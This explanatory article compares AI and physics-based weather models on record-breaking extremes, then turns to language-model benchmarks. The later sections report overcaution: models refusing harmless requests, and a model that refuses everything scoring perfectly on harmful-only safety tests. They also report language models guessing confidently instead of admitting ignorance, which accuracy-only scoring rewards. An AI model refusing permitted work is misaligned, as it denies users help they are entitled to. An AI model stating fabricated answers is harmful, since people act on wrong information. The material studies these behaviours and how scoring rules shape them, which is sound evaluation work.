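Two things could make an AI model forecast a record heatwave as too mild. Training on squared error shrinks uncertain forecasts towards the mean, and the network may also be unable to predict values beyond those it has seen. The distinction matters because a new loss function or an ensemble could fix the shrinkage, while a failure to extrapolate might require different training data, such as extreme storms simulated by a physics-based model.

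Some of the evidence from Zhang and colleagues points to extrapolation as a cause of the gap between HRES and the AI models. Smoothing increases with lead time, so smoothing alone should widen the gap on later days, but the gap was widest at the start. This is not conclusive, because AI models also tend to become more accurate relative to HRES at longer lead times, which could narrow the gap.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), describes a similar pattern in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, which broke national records by several degrees. At short lead times, HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather during the heatwave, but not in ordinary summers. HRES did worse than both models on the sharp drop in temperature after the peak.

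The training dates make the results harder to interpret. GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 came from a version trained on data up to 2019, two years past the end of the period that defined the records. Its developers had fine-tuned the operational version on ECMWF data for 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. So some of the events counted as unprecedented were in the training data or had precedents in the two extra years. That should have helped GraphCast, and HRES still beat it, so the comparison between the two stands, but a weak forecast of an event that was in the training data is not a failure to extrapolate.

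### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

Researchers can isolate the effect of the training data by training the same model with and without the extremes. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it does not appear in the historical record.

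The lower the air pressure at the centre of a cyclone, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues trained one version of the model after deleting every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5. They trained a second version on all the data, and a third after deleting the same number of samples at random while keeping the strong cyclones. They trained five copies of each version, with different random starting values. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, defined as those whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

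The two versions whose training data included strong cyclones forecast the storms fairly well, but made them somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, a storm strengthened normally until its pressure neared 988 hPa, then strengthened much more slowly and barely got below 980 hPa. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, that version predicted that the storm would weaken. A few of its forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the model had become unstable.

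In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 mph in 24 hours. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from each of the two better versions predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, although about a day late. Every forecast from the version without strong cyclones kept the pressure above 980 hPa for five days, which would have suggested a moderate Category 3 storm to anyone issuing a warning.

Smoothing cannot explain the difference, because all the versions had the same architecture and training loss. Nor can the quantity of data, since random deletion did little harm. The average scores did not reveal the problem. The version without strong cyclones had about the same RMSE as the others for global weather and for the tropics, and it matched them on cyclone tracks and on weaker cyclones.

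Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model on data that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions could forecast Category 5 storms in that basin, though less well than the model trained on all the data. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong storms there did about as well as the full model. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. The training data still contained many with pressures below 988 hPa, but these storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, and their winds and pressures are related differently than in tropical cyclones.

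The experiment is good evidence that FourCastNet cannot extrapolate from Category 1 and 2 cyclones to Category 5. That is a big jump, though, whereas a temperature record can be broken by a fraction of a degree. The experiment also covers only one model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect similar limits in other AI models because those learn in much the same way, but they describe this as speculation. *StormGen*, an AI model that generates rainstorms, may be a counterexample. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that after training without the 96 most extreme storm samples, including Hurricane Harvey, StormGen still produced storms longer and more intense than the cut-off. However, the researchers told it to generate storms of an extreme type, so it did not have to predict that one was coming.

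### The Dubai rainfall of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, 144 mm of rain fell at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier. In ERA5, the 12-hour rainfall averaged over a box 100 km wide around the city peaked at 60 mm, while the highest value there in the AI models' training data was 33 mm. If AI models could not predict more rain than the local maximum in their training data, they should have failed badly on this storm.

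In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that two AI models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, both forecast a peak of more than 50 mm of rain five days before the Dubai storm. They placed the storm in about the right location, and their timing was off by at most 12 hours. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still forecast more than 40 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also predicted the event well, so the Dubai storm does not show an advantage for AI.

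Sun and colleagues think the models succeeded by learning from similar storms in other places, which they call *translocation*. The rain came from an ordinary type of mid-latitude storm that had reached an unusual place. The training data contained many such storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. When Sun and colleagues traced which inputs affected GraphCast's six-hour forecast for Dubai, they found some influence from almost the whole globe. This shows that the network could have learned from distant storms, but not that it did. Retraining GraphCast without those storms would test this directly, but it was too expensive.

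The third model, FuXi, forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead, less than the old local maximum of 33 mm. The same network forecast 44 mm one day ahead, so it was able to extrapolate beyond that maximum. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the five-day shortfall to smoothing.

They also looked at five storms from 2020 to 2023 that dropped about 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included even heavier rain from similar storms, yet its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Here too, the failure does not require extrapolation. The storms were near the upper end of that data, though, and both smoothing and the small number of similar examples could have weakened the forecasts.

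These cases suggest that the deficit Zhang and colleagues measured has more than one cause. They defined records locally, and a temperature that is unprecedented in one cell may be common in another. For many of their records, a model could in principle have learned from other places, as GraphCast apparently did for Dubai. The cyclone experiment shows a real limit when the training data contain no similar storm of that strength, but it does not show how many of the 2020 records also lacked a precedent anywhere. Smoothing probably explains much of the rest of the deficit.

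Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because these ensembles learn from the same ERA5 data, but did not test any. Messori and colleagues found only a handful of studies of record-breaking weather among 73 peer-reviewed papers, and nearly all the evaluations used single-forecast models trained on squared error. Early results for ensembles suggest otherwise. Wessel and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues both found that AI ensembles outperformed ECMWF's on record heat, and *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that two operational AI ensembles had a larger lead near tropical cyclones than globally.

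## The same question asked again with scores that weight the tail

Zhang and colleagues ranked HRES ahead of the AI models on record-breaking weather, but their main test counted only cases in which a record occurred, so it did not penalise false alarms. Researchers in Karlsruhe and Leipzig have since repeated the comparison with scores that emphasise extremes and also penalise false alarms. In most of these tests, the AI models match or beat the physics-based ones.

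### Weighting thresholds instead of days

While the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold, the *threshold-weighted CRPS* (twCRPS) adds up only those at or above a chosen value *t*:

twCRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*, for *z* from *t* upwards

For an ensemble, a shortcut is to replace every member below *t* with *t*, do the same with the outcome, and then calculate the ordinary CRPS.

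For the town with a record of 40 °C, we can set *t* to 40. Some summer days there have a 10% chance of 42 °C and a 90% chance of 36 °C, so the honest forecast gives a 0.9 probability that the temperature will stay at or below any *z* between 40 and 42 °C. The right value is 0 on a record day, which gives a score of 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, and 1 on an ordinary day, which gives a score of 0.1² × 2 = 0.02.

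| Forecast | twCRPS, record day | twCRPS, ordinary day | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 42 °C | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 42 °C for certain | 0 | 2 | 1.80 |
| 36 °C for certain | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |

The alarmist still scores best on record days, but false alarms on the other 90% of days worsen its average, and the honest forecast has the best average overall.

The twCRPS stays proper because each of the Brier scores in it covers every day, and a sum of proper scores is proper. Its weights depend on the threshold *z* and are the same whatever happens, whereas restricting a score to record days weights it by the outcome *y*, which changes the mix of days. The twCRPS is not strictly proper, though, because two forecasts that agree above 40 °C get the same score even if one is much worse at milder temperatures.

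The weighting also exposes the failure that the average CRPS hid in the cloudburst example. In that example, one day in 500 had an even chance of 50 mm of rain, and a model with only dry members scored about 2.5% worse than the correct forecast. With a threshold of 25 mm, days on which neither the members nor the rain come near 25 mm add nothing to the score. On the remaining day, the correct forecast scores 6.25 mm and the dry one scores an average of 12.5 mm, which is twice as bad.

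Choosing days by the forecast, which Zhang and colleagues tried as a second test, would also have been unsafe, because developers can influence which days count. In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Taggart (2021) gives the hypothetical example of a weather agency that compares two rain models, A and B, on heavy rain, and lets B's developers see A's forecast first. If the agency counts days when either model forecasts at least 20 mm, B's developers can forecast exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that figure to score better than A's, which adds days that favour B to the test. If the agency counts days by A's forecast alone, B's developers have nothing to gain by cheating, but A's developers can keep every forecast below 20 mm and leave no days to compare.

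### Ranking single forecasts by the information in them

GraphCast and HRES each forecast a single value, so the twCRPS has no probabilities to score. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) derived probabilities from these values using *isotonic distributional regression*. For a given place and lead time, the method sorts a year of forecasts from lowest to highest and pairs each with the observed outcome. It then finds the probabilities with the best average CRPS, subject to the constraint that a higher forecast never gives a lower chance of exceeding any threshold.

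Suppose we sort six forecasts from lowest to highest and list whether the temperature passed 37 °C on each day: no, no, yes, no, yes, yes. The third and fourth days break the rule because a yes comes before a no, so the method averages their outcomes. The fitted chances are 0%, 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%.

For a fixed threshold, only the order of the forecasts matters. Halving every departure from normal doesn't change that order, so a smooth forecast gets the same score as a realistic one with the same information. Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues, who introduced this approach, call the result the *potential CRPS* because it measures how good a forecast could be after an ideal correction. Biegert and colleagues replaced the CRPS with the twCRPS in this approach.

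They tested forecasts of temperature, wind, pressure and rain from GraphCast, FuXi, Pangu-Weather and HRES, using 702 start times in 2020 and 29,040 points around the globe. They used ERA5 as the reference for every model, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used a different one for HRES. The ranking hardly changed as the threshold rose from everyday values to all-time records. On records for the calendar month, GraphCast scored better than HRES for every variable, kind of record and lead time, and FuXi was usually close to GraphCast or ahead of it.

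This is good evidence that the smooth AI maps contain information about extremes, but three features of the test limit what it shows about records. The researchers used a grid of 1.5°, or roughly 170 km, which removes much of the detail that HRES produces. They also fitted the probabilities to the same year they scored. Finally, records are scarce at any one place. Only a third of the points had a heat record in 2020, with about three each on average, and only a fifth had a wind record, with an average of 1.3. If a point's only record fell on the day with the third-highest forecast, the method gives each of the top three days a one-in-three chance, which nobody could have known beforehand.

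Biegert and colleagues checked the second problem by fitting the method to Pangu-Weather and HRES forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applying it to those from 2020. The ranking mostly stayed the same for the hottest and coldest 1% of cases. The check can't be done for records, because the fitted distributions contain only values from the fitting years. Those years are part of the archive that defines the records, so every model gives every record a probability of zero and all the scores are equal.

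### Ensembles compared on record heat

Ensembles already provide probabilities, so they don't need this reconstruction. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of 2022 temperatures over land and found that Google's two ensembles scored better overall than ECMWF's. They also scored the same forecasts on heat records, which they defined much as Zhang and colleagues had, but separately for each hour of the day. They included every day in the score, whether or not a record was set.

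Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the ECMWF raw ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. A standard statistical correction improved ECMWF's score by 14%. GenCast was only slightly better than the corrected ensemble on overall CRPS, so its advantage was larger on records than on ordinary days. The twCRPS, which also accounts for how far a temperature passes the record, gave a similar ranking.

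Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble predicted, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every ECMWF member predicted, even in the forecast issued 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

The Brier scores are better evidence than these shares, although the shares look more dramatic. The shares cover only record days, so an ensemble can improve them by spreading its members too widely. The corrected ECMWF ensemble did as well as WeatherNext 2 on this measure, with 9–16%, even though it forecast records too often.

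A few large heatwaves can account for many of a region's records in a single year. In Australia, GenCast's advantage on records was only 1–2%. Temperature also varies smoothly from place to place, which gives researchers a large sample of extremes. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI ensembles can forecast cyclones or rain beyond the historical record.

### Reference data that disagree about records

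Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's analysis as the reference, then repeated the test with ERA5. Both datasets estimate the same weather, but even with the same thresholds, they often differ on where and when a record occurred. For 2022, the analysis contains 795,818 record cases and ERA5 contains 622,799. Only 317,268 appear in both, although many of the others fall on nearby days or in neighbouring cells. Some of the differences occur over mountains and coasts because the analysis has a grid of about 9 km and ERA5 has one of about 31 km.

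The choice of reference changes the ranking. With ERA5 as the reference, ECMWF's ensemble had a better Brier score for records than both AI ensembles 72 hours ahead (midnight in London), but a worse one 84 hours ahead (noon). Most of the AI models' losses came from events that were records only in the analysis. The AI models had given these events high probabilities, which counted as hits against the analysis but as false alarms against ERA5.

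An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, showed the reverse. It clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all the models when scored against the analysis. An AI model learns the quirks of its training data, so its score depends partly on whether the reference data has the same quirks.

Weather stations provide a separate check, since neither AI ensemble trained on them directly. At 5,778 stations, with records defined from each station's own history, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than ECMWF's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. The AI models therefore still beat ECMWF's ensemble, but by a smaller margin than when scored against the analysis. All the ensembles missed many records at individual stations, where 50–52% were above every member of the AI ensembles and 62–63%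 were above every member of ECMWF's.

### Calibrated overall but wrong in the tail

A good score for extremes does not guarantee that the stated probabilities are right. A forecast is calibrated overall if outcomes fall evenly across its distribution, with a tenth of them below its 10% point, another tenth between the 10% and 20% points, and so on. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define a separate test for the tail, with two conditions at a high threshold *t*. The first concerns occurrence: outcomes should pass *t* as often as the forecast probabilities imply. The second concerns severity. When an outcome *y* does pass *t*, the quantity

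*F*ₜ(*y*) = (*F*(*y*) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*))

should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is the position of the outcome within the part of the forecast above *t*. Strictly, *tail calibration* requires both conditions in the limit, as *t* approaches the highest possible value. In practice, researchers check a few high thresholds.

One of Allen and colleagues' examples, put in terms of temperature, shows that a forecaster can pass the ordinary calibration test and still misjudge the tail. Suppose every temperature from 30 to 40 °C is equally likely. Each day a forecaster tosses a coin and announces either that every value from 20 to 40 °C is equally likely or that every value from 30 to 50 °C is. The outcome always lands in the upper half of the first range or the lower half of the second. Over many days these errors cancel and the outcomes spread evenly across the forecast ranges,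 so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall. But the errors don't cancel in the tail. Temperatures above 39 °C occur on 10% of days, while the forecasts give them a chance of 5% or 55%, which averages 30%.

The same problem appears in real forecasts. Allen and colleagues used two standard statistical methods, which assume differently shaped distributions, to correct ECMWF's one-day rain forecasts for 112 European stations from 2017 and 2018. Both methods made the forecasts much better calibrated overall. The first was also calibrated for heavy rain, but the second gave heavy rain far too little probability. The second method's CRPS was about 1% better, so anyone choosing by CRPS would have picked it.

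Google's ensembles did well on this test for record heat. Records occurred 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied, and the ratio for GenCast was about 0.95. The ratio was 1.48 for ECMWF's raw ensemble, which gave records too little probability, and 0.72 for the corrected one.

### Training for the tail

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) asked in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* whether a different loss could produce calibrated tails. They trained three kinds of model to correct the UK Met Office's three-day wind forecasts at 124 stations: a simple linear correction, a neural network that outputs a distribution of a fixed shape, and a generative network that can produce a distribution of any shape. They treated wind above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5%, as extreme.

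None of the three networks was reliably calibrated for strong winds after training on the CRPS alone. The team trained 100 copies of each network that differed only in the random elements of training. The copies of the fixed-shape network had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration ranged from fairly good to very poor, so the usual scores could not be used to identify which copies were reliable for strong winds.

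The researchers then added a term to the loss, either the twCRPS or a direct penalty on tail miscalibration. The table shows the changes in error relative to training on the CRPS alone, so negative numbers are improvements. For the two networks, it shows the change in the average over the 100 copies.

| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
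| Linear correction | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| Linear correction | twCRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Fixed-shape network | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| Fixed-shape network | twCRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
| Generative network | twCRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

The direct penalty improved the tail most for two of the models but made the forecasts noticeably worse elsewhere. The linear model's overall miscalibration rose by 187%, though from a small base. The twCRPS term roughly halved tail miscalibration in all three models and barely affected the CRPS, which makes it the more attractive option, at least for moderately extreme winds. The team could not study far rarer winds because the data contained too few.

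### A limit on what scores can detect

A bigger dataset would not entirely solve the problem further out in the tail. Jonas Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb proved in 2019 that, for any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. The theorem also covers weighted scores such as the twCRPS. Allen and colleagues extended it to show that using several scores together does not help.

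A made-up rain forecast shows how this can happen. The true chance of more than *x* cm of rain is e^(−*x*). The forecaster gives this distribution a weight of 99.9% and gives the other 0.1% to a distribution in which the chance is 1/(1 + *x*)². The second chance shrinks much more slowly as *x* grows, so it eventually dominates the forecast however small its weight. The true chance of more than 20 cm is 1 in 485 million, but the forecaster says 1 in 440,000. Yet the expected CRPS rises only from 0.5 to 0.50000003. Even a twCRPS restricted to rain above 15 cm worsens by just 0.03%, although the forecast chance of passing that threshold is nearly 14 times the true chance.

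Weighted scores can still be useful for comparing models on events that occur in the data, which is how the Karlsruhe and Leipzig groups used them. But the theorem means that a good score doesn't prove a model's probabilities are sound for events far beyond the data. A tail calibration check would in principle reveal the rain forecaster's error, though only after tens of millions of days. A forecaster who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather can also pass the check by issuing the long-term climate distribution every day.

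### What remains for the reader of a single map

Many users still receive a single forecast map with no probabilities. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such maps over land for 2022, testing HRES against GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the original record study, is a co-author. Every model started from ECMWF's analysis and was scored against it, which may slightly favour HRES because ECMWF uses HRES in producing that analysis.

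When they counted only the record days, HRES generally had the lowest squared error for heat, cold and wind, as in the original study. HRES had the best threshold-weighted potential CRPS at short lead times, but not consistently at longer ones. They also used a version of squared error that Taggart designed to emphasise values beyond a threshold, and HRES had by far the worst results on this score at longer lead times.

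Forecasters get the best Taggart score on average by reporting the mean, so the score penalises false alarms heavily. With a record of 40 °C, the penalty is 4 points for forecasting 38 before a day of 42, and 12 points for forecasting 42 before a day of 38. In the town with a 10% chance of 42 °C, a forecast of 42 has an average penalty of 18 points, compared with 0.4 for any forecast of 40 or below. The score is a sound way to judge estimates of the mean, but it favours AI models trained on squared error and suits few people who need warnings.

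Biegert and colleagues separated this score into a part for information and a part for calibration. The models had similar amounts of information about records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and differed mainly in calibration. Their error rates for heat, pooled over lead times of one to ten days, show what that means in practice. For every 100 records that occurred, the maps would have given these results:

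| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught 26 more heat records than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms, a little over three for each extra record caught. For cold and wind, the ratio was about two. For someone who acts on the map as it stands, HRES is better if missing a heat record does more harm than about three false alarms, as it may for a hospital or a power grid. Otherwise, Aurora's map is better.

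This supports a narrower conclusion than the one Zhang and colleagues drew: maps from AI models trained on squared error show too few records, and HRES shows more of the records that occur. HRES has this advantage mostly because it is a single run that hasn't been averaged, not because the physics-based model contains more information about the weather. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days HRES was hotter than the mean of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80% of cases, and so had a much smaller error, although both come from ECMWF's physics-based system. But when Biegert and colleagues included the oceans and Antarctica, Aurora had a lower error than HRES on observed heat records at every lead time.

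Lam and colleagues corrected for the smoothing in forecasts of ordinary extreme heat, but this is harder to do for records. The user would have to set aside several years of past forecasts that played no part in defining the record. Those years would need to contain enough new records, and most places have too few. Without this correction, HRES remains the better single map for users who can tolerate its false alarms.

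## Question-answering and refusal tests: which hedge does the score reward?

The choice between the HRES and Aurora heat maps depended on how many false alarms a missed record is worth. Tests of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, involve a similar choice about how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Most question-answering tests give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know."

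*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under this rule abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. Over 365 such questions, a model that guesses gains about one point and gives about 364 wrong answers, while a model that admits ignorance gets zero. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

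Accuracy therefore rewards a language model for giving a specific answer with little support, whereas squared error rewards a weather model for forecasting a vague value between the possible outcomes. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a grader score answers out of 10, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could get 3 or 4, while an answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found no reward for abstaining in four dominant benchmarks, and noted that the incentive to guess is more direct when developers also train on a benchmark's questions.

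### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, and state the rule in the question. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so one wrong answer cancels three right ones. With *t* = 0.9, it is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. Abstaining always scores zero.

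| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

School exams have long used milder penalties for wrong answers. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring schemes for multiple-choice tests, includes the traditional deduction of 1/(*N* − 1) points for a wrong answer on a question with *N* options. With four options, the deduction is a third of a point, so a blind guess earns zero points on average. If the model can rule out even one option, guessing raises its expected score.

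A single threshold tests only whether a model's confidence is above or below it. At *t* = 0.75, a model should answer whether it is 76% or 99% sure. Using many thresholds tests its confidence more fully. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) rescales the rule so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. If a model answers whenever its confidence exceeds the threshold, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is half the difference between its accuracy and its Brier score, a proper scoring rule. The model can therefore raise its average by getting more answers right or by judging more accurately how likely its answers are to be right.

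Some tests penalize wrong answers without stating the penalty in the prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) asked document-search assistants questions and deducted four points per wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile above 80% confidence. This measures how cautious the products are as sold. Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the penalty, because the right level of caution depends on it and a model can't adjust to a penalty it isn't given.

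### Which models change places

The effect on rankings can be large. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty 1 |
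|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it was wrong on more than three quarters of the questions. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and was right slightly more often than o4-mini, 21.8% against 20.2%. It scored lower in the first test because it declined to answer more often, not because it had less knowledge.

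AA-Omniscience, a test of expert knowledge in fields such as law, health and engineering, uses the same one-point penalty. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, reported that at the test's launch in November 2025 xAI's Grok 4 ranked first on accuracy, while Anthropic's models scored well with the penalty because they gave fewer wrong answers. The company also reported that in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%. With the penalty, GPT-5.5 came third with 20 points, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with 26, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*.

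At the start of November 2026, the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also depended on the penalty. Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 68%, but came third on the penalised score with 46. Gemini 4 Carbon led on the penalised score with 54. The published rates imply that Carbon was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%, while Fable 5.1 was wrong on 22%. The next table applies other penalties to the same answers.

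| Model | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |

The two models tie at a penalty of about half a point. Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who can easily check its answers, and Carbon is better for someone who will act on its answers without checking them. Either model might have answered differently if told about a larger penalty, so the last two columns are only a rough guide.

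The test also measures a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, even though only Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A model that declines every question has a rate of zero, while one that gets 90% of the questions right and guesses wrongly on the rest has a rate of 100%, even though it is wrong on only 10% of the questions.

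The penalised AA-Omniscience score now also counts towards a widely followed general ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists AA-Omniscience as one of the index's nine tests. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations.

### Tests that a model can win by refusing

A model that refuses every request also gets a perfect score on a safety test that sends only harmful requests and counts the harmful answers. Similarly, a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have beaten Finley on accuracy. To catch this, some tests add harmless requests and count *over-refusals*, the harmless ones that the model refuses. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes XSTest as having 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them.

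The table shows three hypothetical models on XSTest, assuming that every answer to an unsafe prompt is harmful. The last column is Peirce's 1884 score, which here is the refusal rate on unsafe prompts minus the rate on safe ones.

| Model | Harmful answers | Over-refusals | Handled correctly | Peirce's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 250 | 44% | 0 |
| Answers everything | 200 | 0 | 56% | 0 |
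| Refuses 90% of unsafe and 10% of safe prompts | 20 | 25 | 90% | 0.80 |

Combining all the prompts into one accuracy figure would recreate Finley's problem in reverse. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, a model that answers everything handles 99.9% of requests correctly. Reporting the two refusal rates separately avoids this, but readers must then decide how to weigh one against the other. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy, and says there is no framework for managing such trade-offs.

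One option is to cap over-refusals. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a study of ways to make models refuse selectively, counts a method as usable only if the model refuses at most 10% of harmless prompts. Two of the methods it compares sometimes refused more harmful prompts, but only by exceeding this limit. A cap doesn't reward refusing fewer harmless prompts than it allows, so a developer may as well let the model refuse the full 10%. That would be a lot in ordinary use. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the model would refuse about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one.

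Older over-refusal tests are becoming less useful for comparing models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models and found little room left to improve on the classic over-refusal sets. Newer tests are harder. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs prompts that name the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other for advocacy or persuasion. Other prompts put alarming words in harmless settings, such as "morphine" in academic chemistry. A model that reacts only to the topic or the vocabulary will fail one half of the test.

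*RefusalBench* (2026) argues that refusal rate alone misranks models on biology. Its main test gives 19 models 141 prompts about biological research. A model that rarely refuses these may be good at recognising legitimate science, or it may refuse nothing at all. The paper therefore adds 15 prompts that a model should refuse, each asking for usable instructions for an explicitly harmful goal, and gives each one to every model five times. It counts a request blocked by a provider's content filter as a refusal. That makes sense from the user's side, but it mixes the model's own refusals with the filter's blocks.

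### Grading how bad an answer is

A count of harmful answers gives each one the same weight, however severe it is. The automatic grader in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* judges refusal and harm separately, because a model that doesn't refuse may still give no useful help. But its "harmful" label covers answers that only begin to comply or just repeat the request, as well as complete instructions. A model that only began to comply ten times would therefore look worse on this count than one that gave working instructions once.

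Graded scores can separate these cases by giving worse faults larger penalties. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) does this for the quality of answers about Saudi dialect and culture, not for safety. Each question has a list of good features that earn points and a list of faults that lose them. Suppose 10 points are available, and an answer earns 4 but loses 12 for invented facts. Its score is (4 − 12)/10, or −80%. Many graders would stop at zero, so an answer that had already lost all its points could include more invented facts without lowering its score. *Beyond Fluency* deliberately allows negative scores, so a misleading answer scores lower than a blank one.

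The same arithmetic would work for harmful answers, but someone has to choose the weights, and the right ones depend on the situation. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up an elevator's capacity limit does more damage than making up the expansion of an acronym, and that overstating the limit on a capacity sign is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. Averaging still hides rare cases. If one answer in 100 falls from 100% to −80%, the mean drops by only 1.8 points.

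### Whether a better score cures overconfidence

The behavior that scores best therefore depends on what the test counts. Plain accuracy rewards a confident guess, a test that counts only harmful answers rewards refusal, and a test that counts only over-refusals rewards compliance. A penalty for wrong answers can make admitting uncertainty the best strategy, but the model must still be able to judge how likely it is to be right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes.

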